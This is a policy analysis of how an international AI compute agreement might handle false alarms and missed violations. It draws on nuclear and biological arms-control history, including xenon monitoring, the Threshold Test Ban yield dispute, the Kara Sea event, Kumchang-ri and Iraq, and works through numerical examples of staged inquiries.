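In 2009, test-ban scientists and isotope producers began holding regular workshops. The producers asked how much xenon a plant could release without noticeably affecting the network, and the scientists settled on a rule of thumb of 5 billion becquerels a day. A plant that released 10 trillion becquerels a day would have to cut its emissions by a factor of 2,000 to meet this guideline. In 2013, Belgium's Institute for Radioelements, a major producer, signed a voluntary pledge to help reduce the effects of its emissions, and the European Union funded equipment for it to test.

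Producers can also help by measuring what leaves their chimneys and sharing the data, even if they don't reduce their emissions. In a 2015 exercise, scientists combined such measurements with weather models to calculate how much xenon a plant had contributed at distant stations, and could subtract this contribution to within 10–15%. If a plant adds 10 units of xenon to a sample, subtraction leaves an uncertainty of 1 to 1.5 units, which is enough to hide a nuclear test that added 1 unit but not one that added 5.

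The CTBTO has to keep measuring the xenon background because it changes over time. Canada's Chalk River facility, once the world's largest source, stopped production in 2018, while global production of molybdenum-99 was growing by about 1.5% a year. Hoffman and Berg (2018) point out that research reactors and power plants would still release xenon even if isotope producers made large cuts.

### What an AI verifier could borrow

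The xenon program is a useful model for handling legitimate work that resembles training. Like isotope plants, data centers that process prompts in synchronized bursts do permitted, valuable work that can look like a violation from a distance. The verifier could meter these operations closely, share the results with the other parties, and set a threshold for each site. Operators might cooperate for the same reason isotope producers do, if sharing data is less of a burden than changing how they work. However, their data would be more commercially sensitive than isotope plants' chimney readings.

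Human review would be harder to apply to AI monitoring because there would be so many alarms. At the rate found in simulation, judging every five-minute power reading separately at 200 data centers would produce about four times as many false alarms a day as the CTBTO's automatic list has events. Software would therefore have to combine readings before people reviewed them. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, also stresses the value of comparing independent sources, as the IAEA does with states' declarations, its own inspections and public information. For AI, such a comparison could catch a mistaken declaration before it led to a dispute.

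*How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) recommends continuous monitoring, with inspections when something unusual appears. Some anomalies would trigger an inspection automatically, because governments are often reluctant to accuse a state with powerful allies. The paper does not specify how to calibrate the trigger. The CTBTO's figures suggest that the trigger should come late in the process, since about 13 innocent events a day remain unexplained even after automatic screening and analysts' review. Graded terms like the IAEA's would also help, because an automatic inspection would then imply only an unresolved anomaly.

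Nuclear monitors have advantages that an AI verifier would lack. Xenon-133 has the same half-life everywhere, and no country can set off an explosion 300 kilometers underground, but engineers can change the software and hardware that determine the rhythm of a training run. Andersson Sundén and colleagues expect AI capabilities to change every 6 to 24 months, whereas inspection procedures for chemical weapons have remained largely usable since 1997. An AI verifier would therefore have to remeasure its error rates much more often.

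Unlike earthquakes, an operator hiding a training run might change its behavior to avoid detection. The IAEA also faces opponents who may adapt, but it has decades of paired measurements from operators and inspectors. The CTBTO has 25 years of reviewed events and six announced nuclear tests to check its detection rate against. By comparison, Kimpson's test of the declared-work monitor lasted 8.8 hours, and no AI verifier has recorded a real violation.

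Governments can start building such a record before they reach an agreement. The test-ban treaty still hasn't entered into force, yet the CTBTO has been collecting data and publishing bulletins since 1999. Data center operators could likewise host meters voluntarily, which would let the parties measure false alarms before negotiating a threshold.

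## Historical cases: the political cost of false accusations and missed violations

A false alarm does much more harm once a government turns it into an accusation. Governments have their own intelligence services, so they can make accusations before a monitoring body finishes its review. Between the 1970s and 2003, the United States suspected the Soviet Union, Russia, North Korea and Iraq of violations that turned out to be unproven or nonexistent, and its suspicion of Iraq helped to start a war. During much of the same period, the Soviet Union ran a large biological weapons program in breach of a treaty, and no other government could prove it.

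### How many inspections were enough in 1963

By 1963, the United States had reduced its demand in stages from 20 inspections a year to seven. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, trace the original figure to the idea of sampling a fifth of the unidentified seismic events on Soviet territory. By July 1962, the proposal was down to 12, and President Kennedy questioned how to justify even that. His science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, thought six to nine would be satisfactory, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of NSC Meeting, July 27*.

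A misunderstanding then made the numbers harder to negotiate. In autumn 1962, the US negotiator Arthur Dean spoke informally with a Soviet deputy foreign minister, without an interpreter. Dean maintained he had suggested eight to ten inspections, but the Soviets apparently understood two to four, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. Khrushchev agreed to two or three, believing he was accepting an American offer. In his *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963), Kennedy replied that Dean had made no such offer.

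Kennedy's advisers tried to tie the number of inspections to the evidence. William Foster, the head of the US disarmament agency, expected 40 to 50 unidentified events a year and thought intelligence might explain as many as half of them. He considered six inspections acceptable, according to the State Department's *Memorandum for the File* (1963). Defense Secretary Robert McNamara put the number of suspicious events at about 60. The State Department's *Memorandum for the Record, February 19* (1963) records his argument that six, or eight to ten, inspections would be enough to prevent a significant test.

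The table shows how much depended on the assumptions. Suppose a country holds six secret tests in a year, and inspectors randomly choose which unidentified events to visit. The table gives their chance of visiting at least one test site. The last column assumes that intelligence has already correctly identified half of the events as natural.

| Inspections a year | 60 unidentified events | 30 unidentified events |
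|---|---|---|
| 3 | 28% | 50% |
| 7 | 54% | 83% |
| 20 | 92% | over 99.9% |

Three inspections with good intelligence would have been nearly as effective as seven without it. Whether a 50% chance of detection is enough depends on how much a secret test would matter and how strongly that chance would deter one, neither of which the calculation measures.

The Soviet Union's main concern was espionage, and Khrushchev later wrote that inspectors would have discovered how weak his country was. Burr and Montford found that Kennedy would have considered six inspections, or even five, but skeptical generals and senators limited what he could concede. In July 1963, Khrushchev withdrew his offer to allow inspections, which ended hopes of a comprehensive test ban.

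### The 150-kiloton limit and a biased calibration

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited US and Soviet underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Both governments said they observed it from 1976, although the US Senate did not approve it until 1990. Distant seismic stations could easily detect a test of that size, but measuring its yield was harder.

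Analysts measured an explosion's seismic magnitude, then converted it into a yield using past tests of known size. Most of these were in Nevada, where hot rock deep underground weakens seismic waves. The rock beneath the Soviet sites weakens them less, so a Soviet test looked bigger than an American test of the same yield. To compensate, analysts had to subtract a correction, known as the *bias*, from the Soviet magnitude. Using the formula for large tests that Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, give for Nevada,

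log₁₀(yield in kilotons) = 1.25 × (magnitude − bias) − 4.95.

The largest Soviet tests after 1976 had a magnitude of about 6.2. The table shows how the estimated yield of such a test depends on the correction.

| Bias subtracted | Estimated yield |
|---|---|
| None | 630 kilotons |
| 0.2, the US government's choice in 1977 | 355 kilotons |
| 0.35, from one seismological method | 230 kilotons |
| 0.45, from two other methods | 173 kilotons |

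US scientists had known since the mid-1960s that the Nevada formula could overestimate yields at other sites. For a 1965 test in Alaska with a yield of 80 kilotons, it gave 300. Even so, the Air Force began reporting Soviet tests far above the limit in 1976, and the Carter administration later protested privately. In 1977, the Air Force's scientific panel agreed that a correction was necessary but recommended one only about half as large as the data suggested. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) explains that the panel wanted to be fairly sure of not underestimating a Soviet test.

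That preference was a judgment about which of the two errors would do more harm, and the panel built it into the measurement, so policymakers received yields about twice the best estimate. If the panel had reported its best estimate and left policymakers to choose a low threshold for raising concerns, they would have known how cautious the system was and could have adjusted it.

A different alarm threshold would not have solved the problem. The government described its method as accurate to within a factor of two, meaning that 95% of measurements of a 150-kiloton test should fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. A verifier who raised an alarm only above 300 kilotons would falsely accuse a country testing exactly at the limit about one time in 40. But if the correction is too small by 0.25, the typical reading for that test rises to 308 kilotons and the false-alarm rate to about 53%. As in plutonium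 accounting, more measurements would not have removed the bias.

From 1981 to 1990, the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations, and officials misrepresented the uncertainty. Pentagon witnesses told Congress that a test measured at 150 kilotons might really be 300, as if the Soviets could count on such an error. Van der Vink and Paine point out that a country planning a 300-kiloton test would have less than a one in 40 chance of a reading at or below 150, and an equal chance of one above 600. In 1988, the director of the US disarmament agency treated the lack of certainty about compliance as a reason to think a violation likely.

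The dispute helped delay a data exchange that could have settled it. The treaty required the two sides to exchange data on tests of known yield after ratification, so that each could calibrate its measurements. Because the United States didn't ratify, the exchange had to wait until 1988. The Reagan administration insisted on a new method that used a cable near the explosion to measure the shock wave. When both countries tried this method on an American test in 1988, the measured yield was reportedly 155 to 163 kilotons, apparently over the limit. US officials said the test had complied, and Soviet seismologists estimated its yield at 140 kilotons.

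In 1990, the Bush administration stopped alleging "likely" violations and wrote only that past evidence had suggested some tests were too large. The Senate approved the treaty that September. Soviet compliance is still not completely certain. Even with a bias of 0.45, Evernden and Marsh calculated an average of about 175 kilotons for the five largest tests, though they thought rock properties or small errors in the formula might explain the excess. The treaty also allowed for one or two slight, unintended breaches a year.

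van der Vink and Paine argue that the main obstacle was political, since officials who wanted to keep testing could use doubts about verification to resist stricter limits. The two were critics of that policy, but a former Pentagon official gave a similar account in 1988. He explained that some colleagues welcomed long discussions of the cable method because it was useless for monitoring a complete ban. The charge of cheating also gave outside opponents an argument. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984) treated Soviet violations as a fact.

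### The Kara Sea earthquake

On August 16, 1997, seismic stations recorded a magnitude 3.5 event near Novaya Zemlya, the Arctic island where Russia had its nuclear test site. Russia had signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty the year before. Within about an hour, computers at the treaty's prototype data center placed the event at sea. Ringdal and his Norwegian colleagues confirmed that it was at least 100 kilometers from the test site (Ringdal 1997).

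Two days after the event, the CIA alerted policymakers that Russia had probably conducted a nuclear test. Smith (1997) reconstructed the error in *U.S. Officials Acted Hastily In Nuclear Test Accusation*. Satellite photographs from the same week showed equipment and cables going into the ground at the test site, much as similar photographs had before past explosions. Analysts discarded readings from stations in Russia and Sweden that they considered poorly calibrated, which left the test site within the range of possible locations. They still thought the event had probably occurred at sea, but the alert placed it at the test site without qualification and gave the coordinates of an old nuclear test.

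The United States protested to Russia's ambassador in Washington and to the Foreign Ministry in Moscow. In late August, it said publicly that the event had "explosive characteristics" but that it had reached no conclusion. Sykes describes in *Small Earthquake Near Russian Test Site Leads to U.S. Charges of Cheating* how newspapers ran headlines about a suspected nuclear test above much less certain stories.

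Richards and Kim (1997), seismologists at Columbia University, found strong evidence that the event was an earthquake. The sea there is about 400 meters deep, and nobody had seen the drilling operation that an underwater test would require. A smaller shock followed four hours later, as often happens after earthquakes. At a station in Finland, the time between the arrivals of the first and second types of wave was about eight seconds longer than for a past explosion at the test site, so the source had to be farther from the station than the test site was. The relative strength of the two wave types also matched an earthquake.

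The preparations at the test site also had an innocent explanation. Russia said it was carrying out weapons experiments that involved no nuclear fission, and the United States had done similar work in Nevada that summer. US analysts treated the preparations and the tremor as evidence of the same nuclear test, but the two were probably unrelated.

Correcting the mistake took longer than making it. By early September, the CIA-led committee had accepted that the event occurred at sea and was unrelated to the test site. But in mid-October, an official at the National Security Council still told Smith that it was more likely than not an explosion. On November 4, 80 days after the event, the CIA (1997) announced that an outside panel had found the event almost certainly unconnected with the test site and not nuclear. The panel would not say for certain that it was an earthquake.

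Russia demanded an apology, according to the broadcaster RFE/RL. The accusation also hurt the test ban treaty, which President Clinton submitted to the Senate in September. Richards and Kim complained that some people were using the episode to argue that nobody could verify a test ban. They drew the opposite conclusion, because the stations had located a small earthquake within an hour even though the best-placed station was out of service. Burr and Montford noted that the United States still had not ratified the treaty as of 2003. It's impossible to say how much the false accusation contributed to that.

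### Empty tunnels at Kumchang-ri

In 1998, US officials suspected that North Korea was digging an underground nuclear facility at Kumchang-ri. Building certain new reactors would have violated the Agreed Framework, a 1994 deal that limited the country's nuclear program. A tunnel was weak evidence because North Korea uses underground sites for many purposes, as the former State Department official Quinones observed in *North Korea's Underground Construction*. He accused members of the intelligence community of leaking the suspicion to influence US policy, and advised the government to inspect the site before drawing conclusions.

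North Korea refused the United States access to the suspected nuclear site in November, according to the Los Angeles Times' *N. Korea Bars U.S. Access to Suspected Nuclear Site*. NTI's *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility* reports that North Korea said the site was for storing food and asked for $300 million to allow a visit. The two governments reached a deal in March 1999. The Arms Control Association reported that the United States agreed to help North Korea grow potatoes and continued sending large amounts of food, which it described as purely humanitarian. North Korea later received 600,000 tons of food, worth about $300 million, from the World Food Program and other organizations.

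A team of 14 Americans visited the site in May 1999 and spent days measuring and filming the tunnels. The tunnels were mostly bare rock, and the team found no sign that anyone had ever installed equipment. The State Department's report, published in Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Verdict on North Korean Facility* (1999), concluded that the site did not violate the agreement "at present." Its experts also found the tunnels unsuitable for a plutonium-producing reactor, according to a summary by the Federation of American Scientists. A second team found the site unchanged a year later.

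The visits couldn't establish what the tunnels were for. *US Reassured on Suspect Site as Perry Visits North Korea* (Disarmament Diplomacy, 1999) quotes a State Department spokesman acknowledging that construction had not reached the stage at which relevant equipment would be expected. Critics added that North Korea could still convert the site later. An inspection can clear a site of a present violation but provides little evidence about how the site will be used later. The same limit applies to inspecting a data center that happens to be running permitted work on the day of a visit.

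Of the four alarms, this one caused the least lasting damage. The suspicion led to an inspection, which resolved the immediate question about seven months after North Korea's refusal. But if the food was part of the price, access was expensive. At $300 million a visit, inspecting the ten false alarms per review in the earlier example of 1,000 data centers would cost $3 billion. Paying for access also gives a state a reason to build things that look suspicious.

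### Iraq: a miss followed by a false accusation

During the 1980s, international inspectors visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites while the country secretly worked on a bomb. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) explains that the inspection system focused on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Iraq came close to having a weapon. After the 1991 Gulf War exposed the program, governments greatly strengthened nuclear inspections.

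The miss also affected how US analysts interpreted later evidence, because they did not want to underestimate Iraq again. In October 2002, a US intelligence estimate concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear program. One of the main signals was Iraq's attempt to buy high-strength aluminum tubes. The CIA thought the tubes were for centrifuges to enrich uranium, while specialists at the Department of Energy thought they were probably for another purpose. The tubes turned out to be for artillery rockets.

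UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002. On March 7, 2003, the IAEA reported that it had found no evidence of a revived nuclear program and that documents describing a uranium deal between Iraq and Niger were not authentic. Hans Blix, who led the search for chemical and biological weapons, estimated that the remaining work would take months. The United States and its allies invaded less than two weeks later.

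The US-led Iraq Survey Group reported in 2004 that Iraq had no stockpiles of banned weapons and had ended its nuclear program in 1991. A presidential commission concluded in 2005 that US intelligence had been wrong in almost all its prewar judgments about such weapons. By then, it had taken a war and about two years to establish that the alarm was false. The war and the violence that followed killed nearly 4,500 American troops and well over 100,000 Iraqis.

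The intelligence was not the only reason for the invasion, so the false alarm was not the sole cause of these deaths. The commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed the analysts' conclusions, but it had no authority to investigate how policymakers used them. The invasion went ahead although inspectors had been working in the country, had begun to contradict the accusation and needed only months to finish.

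### The Soviet biological weapons program

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and ratified it in 1975, as NTI's *Russia Biological Overview* notes. The treaty banned biological weapons but set up no inspection system. In the mid-1970s, the Soviet government began building Biopreparat, a weapons research organization that it passed off as civilian. At its peak, the program employed tens of thousands of people, according to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012).

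A strong signal came in 1979, when anthrax killed dozens of people in a Sverdlovsk neighborhood just downwind of a military biological facility. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, while US intelligence analysts increasingly suspected an accidental release. The CIA asked the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson for a second opinion. Documents collected by the National Security Archive show he was skeptical, partly because the medical evidence had gaps and most of the reports came second-hand from Soviet doctors.

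Meselson's objections were reasonable, but the analysts' suspicion was correct. They had noticed the signal, so the error was mainly a failure to establish what it meant. Analysts at the DIA, the Pentagon's intelligence agency, also concluded that the program was far too large for defensive or peaceful purposes. But legitimate vaccine and drug production uses much of the same equipment and expertise, and the treaty gave inspectors no right to visit a suspicious plant.

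The secret began to come out in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, confirmed the program to US officials in the early 1990s. By then, the Soviet Union had been violating the treaty for more than 15 years, while states that complied had given up a weapon their rival was still developing. Russia has since resumed denying that the program existed, and Western officials still have doubts about its compliance.

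A false signal may have encouraged the Soviet Union to violate the ban on biological weapons. FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* describes a US deception campaign in the late 1960s that implied the United States had a secret biological weapons program. Soviet leaders may already have believed that the United States never gave up such weapons, and the campaign probably reinforced that belief. A state that wrongly thinks its rival is cheating may respond by cheating itself, so false alarms can raise the base rate of real violations.

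### Who paid for the errors

The costs fell on different parties, and many went to people who had made no mistake.

| Where the cost fell | False accusations | Missed violations |
|---|---|---|
| The accused or compliant state | The Soviet Union faced nine years of formal charges over its tests | States that kept the biological weapons ban were at a disadvantage |
| The accuser's credibility | The United States had to retreat over the Kara Sea and Iraq | Allies and experts doubted correct warnings that nobody could prove |
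| The monitoring body | Critics dismissed seismic monitoring even where it had worked | The IAEA's inspections of Iraq lost credibility after 1991 |
| The agreement | The dispute over yields helped delay ratification until 1990 | Distrust of the biological weapons treaty outlasted the Soviet Union |
| Lives and war | A false accusation helped justify the invasion of Iraq | The Sverdlovsk accident killed dozens of people |

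Harm to monitoring bodies is the easiest to overlook. In the Kara Sea case, the test-ban data center identified the right location within an hour, yet opponents used a CIA mistake as an argument against the treaty. The Pentagon withdrew permission for the center's director to present the center's analysis at a conference that September, which made it harder for others to learn that the system had worked. An AI verifier could be harmed in the same way if a member state publicly made an accusation based on its own intelligence.

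The harm from false accusations also varies so much that an average is almost useless. The threshold rule requires the harm from a false *alarm*, and most alarms never become accusations. Suppose an ordinary inquiry does one unit of harm, but one false alarm in 1,000 leads to a crisis that does 10,000 units. The average is then about 11 units, ten of which come from the crisis. Halving the chance of a crisis would reduce the average to about six, which would justify a lower threshold and let the verifier catch more violations.

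### Threshold, calibration or politics

Of these cases, only Kumchang-ri resembles the textbook trade-off between sensitivity and false alarms. US officials had a low threshold for suspicion, their suspicion was unfounded, and the main burden was checking the site. A higher threshold would have avoided the visit, but it would also have made a real underground reactor easier to hide.

In the yield dispute, the harm began with a biased calibration and grew because officials repeated the charge after scientists had explained the error. In the Kara Sea case, raising the alarm was defensible because the event was near a test site showing signs of activity. The damage came from a garbled alert, a protest within days and slowness to back down. In Iraq, the United States acted on weak signals before inspectors could finish testing them. Changing the alarm threshold would not have exposed the Soviet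 biological program, because suspicion was already widespread and the treaty provided no way to confirm it.

Waiting for more evidence would have prevented the Kara Sea protest and perhaps the war in Iraq. But it did not settle the question of Sverdlovsk, where the decisive information came from a defector a decade later. Waiting therefore helped only where someone could gather better evidence in the meantime.

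These cases can't be used to estimate error rates. There are few of them, and historians and journalists wrote about them because they became scandals. Alarms that analysts quickly explained rarely leave a public record. The disputed Kara Sea event, for example, doesn't show how easily governments dismissed the many other events that the CTBTO's screening left unexplained. A study of famous false accusations will therefore overstate the political damage that a false alarm usually does.

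The record of missed violations is incomplete because a violation that stays hidden never becomes a case. Baker found no known major failures in the strongest nuclear monitoring systems, but that finding can't account for failures nobody discovered. Secrecy also limits what outsiders can learn about the cases that did become public. The US government withheld Soviet yield data even after Moscow had agreed to its release, and many US reports on the Soviet biological program are still classified.

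Much of the evidence also comes from participants in the disputes. Several of the seismologists who criticized the US accusations wanted to show that a test ban was verifiable, and the officials they criticized had reasons to defend earlier decisions. The physical evidence that the Kara Sea event was an earthquake is strong regardless of who presents it. Claims about motives, such as the suggestion that US officials exaggerated Soviet violations to protect the US testing program, are much harder to verify.

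## Proposals: from an alarm to an accusation

Published designs for AI agreements describe sensors in much more detail than the steps that should follow an alarm. Most would begin with an inquiry and escalate only if it fails to clear the site. They don't give error rates for these steps, so the number of innocent operators who would face an inquiry or an accusation has to be worked out separately.

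### What the designs would do with an alarm

Baker and colleagues have the fullest plan for evidence that is suspicious but inconclusive. The verifier first asks the operator to explain. If the explanation doesn't resolve the suspicion, the verifier concentrates its ordinary methods on the site, for instance by checking a larger sample of the work or interviewing more employees. It then turns to methods the agreement would normally rule out, up to letting inspectors read the operator's code. In an extreme case, it could demand that the operator switch off some or all of its chips during the investigation.

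Daley gives more detail on the consequences of an established breach, which would be graduated, starting with measures such as enhanced inspection or the suspension of reciprocal market access. Daley also wants challenges resolved quickly, because the other side gets no warning if a forbidden run is found only after someone has copied the finished model.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) proposes automating most checks and turning to human assessors when a result looks wrong. The assessors would work in a data center that both sides control, examine data that the operator agreed to show them, and send out one bit per judgment, indicating "compliant" or "not compliant." The most extreme version would have them live in isolation for years to protect the operator's secrets.

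Scher and Thiergart don't cover enforcement, but they expect physical inspections to substitute for many technical tools that don't exist yet. Scher later wrote a much stricter draft agreement with other colleagues. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it would require operators to power off any hardware whose compliance the verifier can't confirm, and the verifier would keep checking that the hardware stayed off.

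False alarms get less attention. Baker and colleagues judged verification methods partly by how often they raise false alarms, but their escalation plan doesn't specify how strong the evidence must be at each step. Daley notes that false-alarm rates can be measured and regards the tolerable rate as a political decision. Scher and Thiergart's executive summary discusses how a state might evade monitoring, but not how often a compliant data center would look suspicious. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of their work also focuses on evasion, warning that indirect monitoring is hard to secure against an adversary.

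Harack and colleagues calculate a combined error rate, but only for misses. If a violator has a 20% chance of evading one mechanism and a 5% chance of evading another, it has a 1% chance of evading both, provided the two are independent. This assumes that an alarm from either mechanism is enough, but under that rule the false alarms from both mechanisms also add up.

### Treating every miss as decisive

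A verifier could accept many false alarms because a single missed violation might be irreversible. Daley allows that a large enough lead in AI could give a state a lasting advantage. If so, a missed training run could defeat the purpose of the agreement, while an innocent operator would lose some time and money to a false alarm. The rule about powering off unverified hardware follows this logic, since it resolves any doubt against the operator.

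Pausing sites after false alarms would cost little relative to the value of their computing. Suppose a verifier reviews 200 sites every quarter, wrongly flags ten of them each time, and shuts each of those down for two weeks. At $2 per chip-hour, a price Baker and colleagues use in one of their estimates, pausing a site with 10,000 chips costs about $6.7 million. If all the sites are that size, the pauses cost roughly $270 million a year, under 1% of the value of the computing at all 200 sites. An individual operator could still be hit hard, especially if its customers left.

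But a wrongly accused state might withdraw from the agreement and remove its meters, leaving the verifier unable to monitor any of its sites. Suppose a false accusation has a 10% chance of ending the agreement, and that its collapse would be as harmful as an undetected violation. A miss is then ten times as bad as a false accusation. By the threshold formula, the verifier should accuse only if the probability of a violation exceeds one in 11, or about 9%.

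If one of the 200 sites is cheating, an alarm with a 90% detection rate and a 5% false-alarm rate raises the probability that the site triggering it is the violator to only 8%. So even a government that considers a miss catastrophic should not accuse a site on that alarm alone. If the government treated a miss as infinitely harmful, the formula would justify accusing every site regardless of its readings. Fear of a decisive miss is a good reason to investigate alarms readily, though a much weaker reason to make accusations.

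### Accusing only when nearly certain

The opposite policy is to set the alarm threshold so high that false alarms almost never happen. This protects innocent operators and makes it easier for states with valuable secrets to join.

Lowering the alarm's false-alarm rate makes it much less sensitive. If its scores follow bell curves like those in the earlier examples, cutting the rate from 5% to 0.1% reduces the number of honest sites flagged in each review from ten to 0.2. But the detection rate also falls from 90% to 44%, so the verifier would miss more than half of all violations.

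Reluctance to accuse can also turn into tolerance of cheating. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that Washington usually avoids confronting violations because it wants to protect the arms control process, and keeps observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped. This is too sweeping, because for nine years the United States accused the Soviet Union, on weak evidence, of testing violations. But the incentive to avoid confrontation is real. In Avenhaus and Zamir's inspection game, the state cheated more often when the inspector lost more from an alarm.

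A cautious verifier also gives a violator a reason to keep the evidence ambiguous. The violator could split a forbidden project into several pieces, none suspicious enough to justify an accusation. To deter this, Baker and colleagues suggest imposing a partial penalty, or a full one with some probability, when the evidence is inconclusive. But if the evidence leaves a 45% chance that a site is in violation, more than half of such penalties would fall on innocent operators. Extra monitoring would be fairer, since it can confirm or remove the suspicion.

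### Inquiring early and accusing late

A verifier can combine the two policies by using a low threshold to start an inquiry and a high one to make an accusation. Suppose one of 200 sites is in violation, and a site must fail three checks before the verifier accuses it. The rates below are invented, and each applies to the sites that reach that check.

| Stage | Detection rate | False-alarm rate per honest site checked | Honest sites still suspected | Chance the violator is still suspected | Share of suspected sites in violation |
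|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review of monitoring data | 90% | 5% | 9.95 | 90% | 8% |
| Focused inquiry | 90% | 10% | 1.0 | 81% | 45% |
| Inspection with access to the site | 95% | 1% | 0.01 | 77% | 99% |

About ten honest operators have to answer questions in each review, and one has to admit inspectors. With quarterly reviews, the verifier would accuse an innocent operator about once in 25 years. A single test using sensor B, the better of the two hypothetical sensors, would detect only 54% of violations at the same rate of false accusations.

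The drawback of the extra stages is that they give the violator three chances to escape. The verifier misses the violation in the first stage 10% of the time, and in another 13% of cases notices it but later clears the violator. More than half of the misses are therefore violations that had already raised an alarm.

A cleared site therefore deserves more attention than one that never raised an alarm. A site cleared by the focused inquiry still has a 1% chance of being the violator, and one cleared by the final inspection has a 4% chance, compared with 0.05% for a site that passed the first review. The verifier could keep such sites under closer observation for a few months without accusing anyone.

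The inquiry also has to finish in time. Baker and colleagues point out that speeding up detection by a few hours has little value if clarification and political deliberation take days. At a very large site, a forbidden run might end before the third stage is complete, so a precautionary pause makes more sense there, even though it will sometimes stop legitimate work.

### When the stages share their mistakes

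The very low rate of false accusations depends on the stages making independent mistakes, but the same confounder could mislead all of them. For example, an honest site might have a pool of chips that processes prompts, with a power draw that resembles training. The site would fail the first review, and a current probe would then flag it for the same reason. Inspectors could repeat the mistake because their reference recordings don't include prompt processing.

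The next table assumes that one honest site has a 90% chance of failing each stage the confounder affects. The last row shows the worst possible result if each stage keeps its stated average rate across all honest sites but the mistakes fall on the same sites. The violator's detection rate stays at 77% throughout.

| How the mistakes are related | False accusations per review | Share of accusations that are correct |
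|---|---|---|
| Independent at every stage | 0.01 | 99% |
| One confounder misleads the first two stages | 0.02 | 98% |
| One confounder misleads all three stages | 0.74 | 51% |
| Mistakes overlap as much as possible | 2.0 | 28% |

A single unusual site can therefore increase the number of false accusations more than seventyfold. Dependence between the stages affects overall detection much less. Detection would rise to 90% if the stages' misses overlapped as much as possible and fall to 75% if they never overlapped.

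In the second row, the final stage uses a different kind of evidence and keeps its 1% false-alarm rate for the unusual site, so it corrects nearly all the earlier mistakes. This suggests that inspectors who read the code or recompute the work are more useful here than another, more accurate power meter.

Baker and colleagues divide verification into six largely independent layers, including chip features, external sensors, whistleblowers and interviews. Although it is hard to evade all the layers at once, several of them can still raise false alarms about the same compliant site. For example, a secret but permitted military project might produce strange power readings, an incomplete declaration and employees who won't answer questions, all of which would look like signs of a violation.

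Human sources can also raise false alarms. A reward for whistleblowers gives employees a reason to invent allegations, so Baker and colleagues suggest paying only when someone can confirm the claim independently.

### What an inquiry can expose

Starting inquiries readily is a good policy only if they do little harm to innocent states, and they may do a great deal. Coe and Vaynman (2019) explain in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that an arms control deal needs enough transparency to reveal cheating, but the same access can reveal military weaknesses. If what the monitoring state learns gives it too large an advantage, it may be better off breaking the deal and exploiting that advantage.

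In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state decides in each period whether to arm in secret. Let λ be the chance that the effort succeeds in that period, which the other side always notices, and τ the chance that monitoring exposes an unsuccessful effort. The probability that cheating comes to light in that period is

λ + τ(1 − λ).

If λ is 5% and intelligence agencies would detect an unsuccessful effort 20% of the time (τ), the total is 24%. If inspections raise τ to 80%, the total rises to 81%. Greater access therefore deters cheating, but it also shifts the balance of power toward the monitoring state. When even a little access reveals too much, no level of monitoring is both informative enough for one side and safe enough for the other.

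Coe and Vaynman find this problem in several historical cases. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed weaknesses in its forces. The most successful agreement of the period limited large warships, which governments could count through espionage, without inspections. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it expected the United States to use the information to overthrow Saddam Hussein. According to Coe and Vaynman, Iraq was not hiding weapons programs, but its obstruction left other governments unsure whether it was and contributed to the 2003 war.

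Their model allows for missed violations but not for false alarms. In an AI agreement with staged inquiries, the false-alarm rate would determine how often an honest state has to open its sites. At the rates in the three-stage example, an honest site reviewed every quarter has a 64% chance of facing at least one inquiry within five years, and about a 10% chance of having to admit inspectors. A country with 100 such sites would undergo about ten inspections in that time. A government that finds even one such inspection unacceptable would object to the alarm threshold, no matter how rarely the process ends in a false accusation.

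Iraq's behavior also makes it harder to decide how to treat states that refuse access. Baker and colleagues note that the parties could presume that a refusal indicates a violation, as they do in nuclear nonproliferation, or make refusal itself a breach. Without some penalty, any violator could end an inquiry by refusing. But refusal is an imperfect signal of a violation. Suppose 80% of violators would refuse an inspection, as would 20% of honest operators, to protect secrets. For a site that has failed only the first review, a refusal would raise the probability of a violation from 8% to 27%. That justifies further pressure, but nearly three in four of the states that refused would be innocent.

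The designs differ most in how they deal with this problem. Harack and colleagues' one-bit verdict would reveal almost nothing beyond the result. Baker and colleagues would also start with a yes-or-no answer and release more only if necessary, because even a few kilobytes might expose an algorithm. Daley would have the verifier measure how much its methods reveal and give the inspected state auditable records of what it collected and kept. Daley doubts that any such safeguard could prevent all leakage.

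AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* instead proposes that inspectors work alongside employees, question them, examine the hardware and have broad access to digital records. They could probably resolve many alarms within hours, which would reduce both missed violations and false accusations. But Coe and Vaynman's argument implies that rival states would resist this much access, particularly at sites that also do military work.

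### Consulting in private

The United States and the Soviet Union could discuss suspicious evidence in the Standing Consultative Commission without making a public accusation. When their Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) began in 1969, negotiators expected any agreement to lead to disputes about its implementation. Both sides saw a use for a permanent body to handle them, according to the CIA's *Standing Consultative Commission (SCC)* (1976). They established the commission in 1972, along with agreements that limited missile defenses and offensive nuclear weapons.

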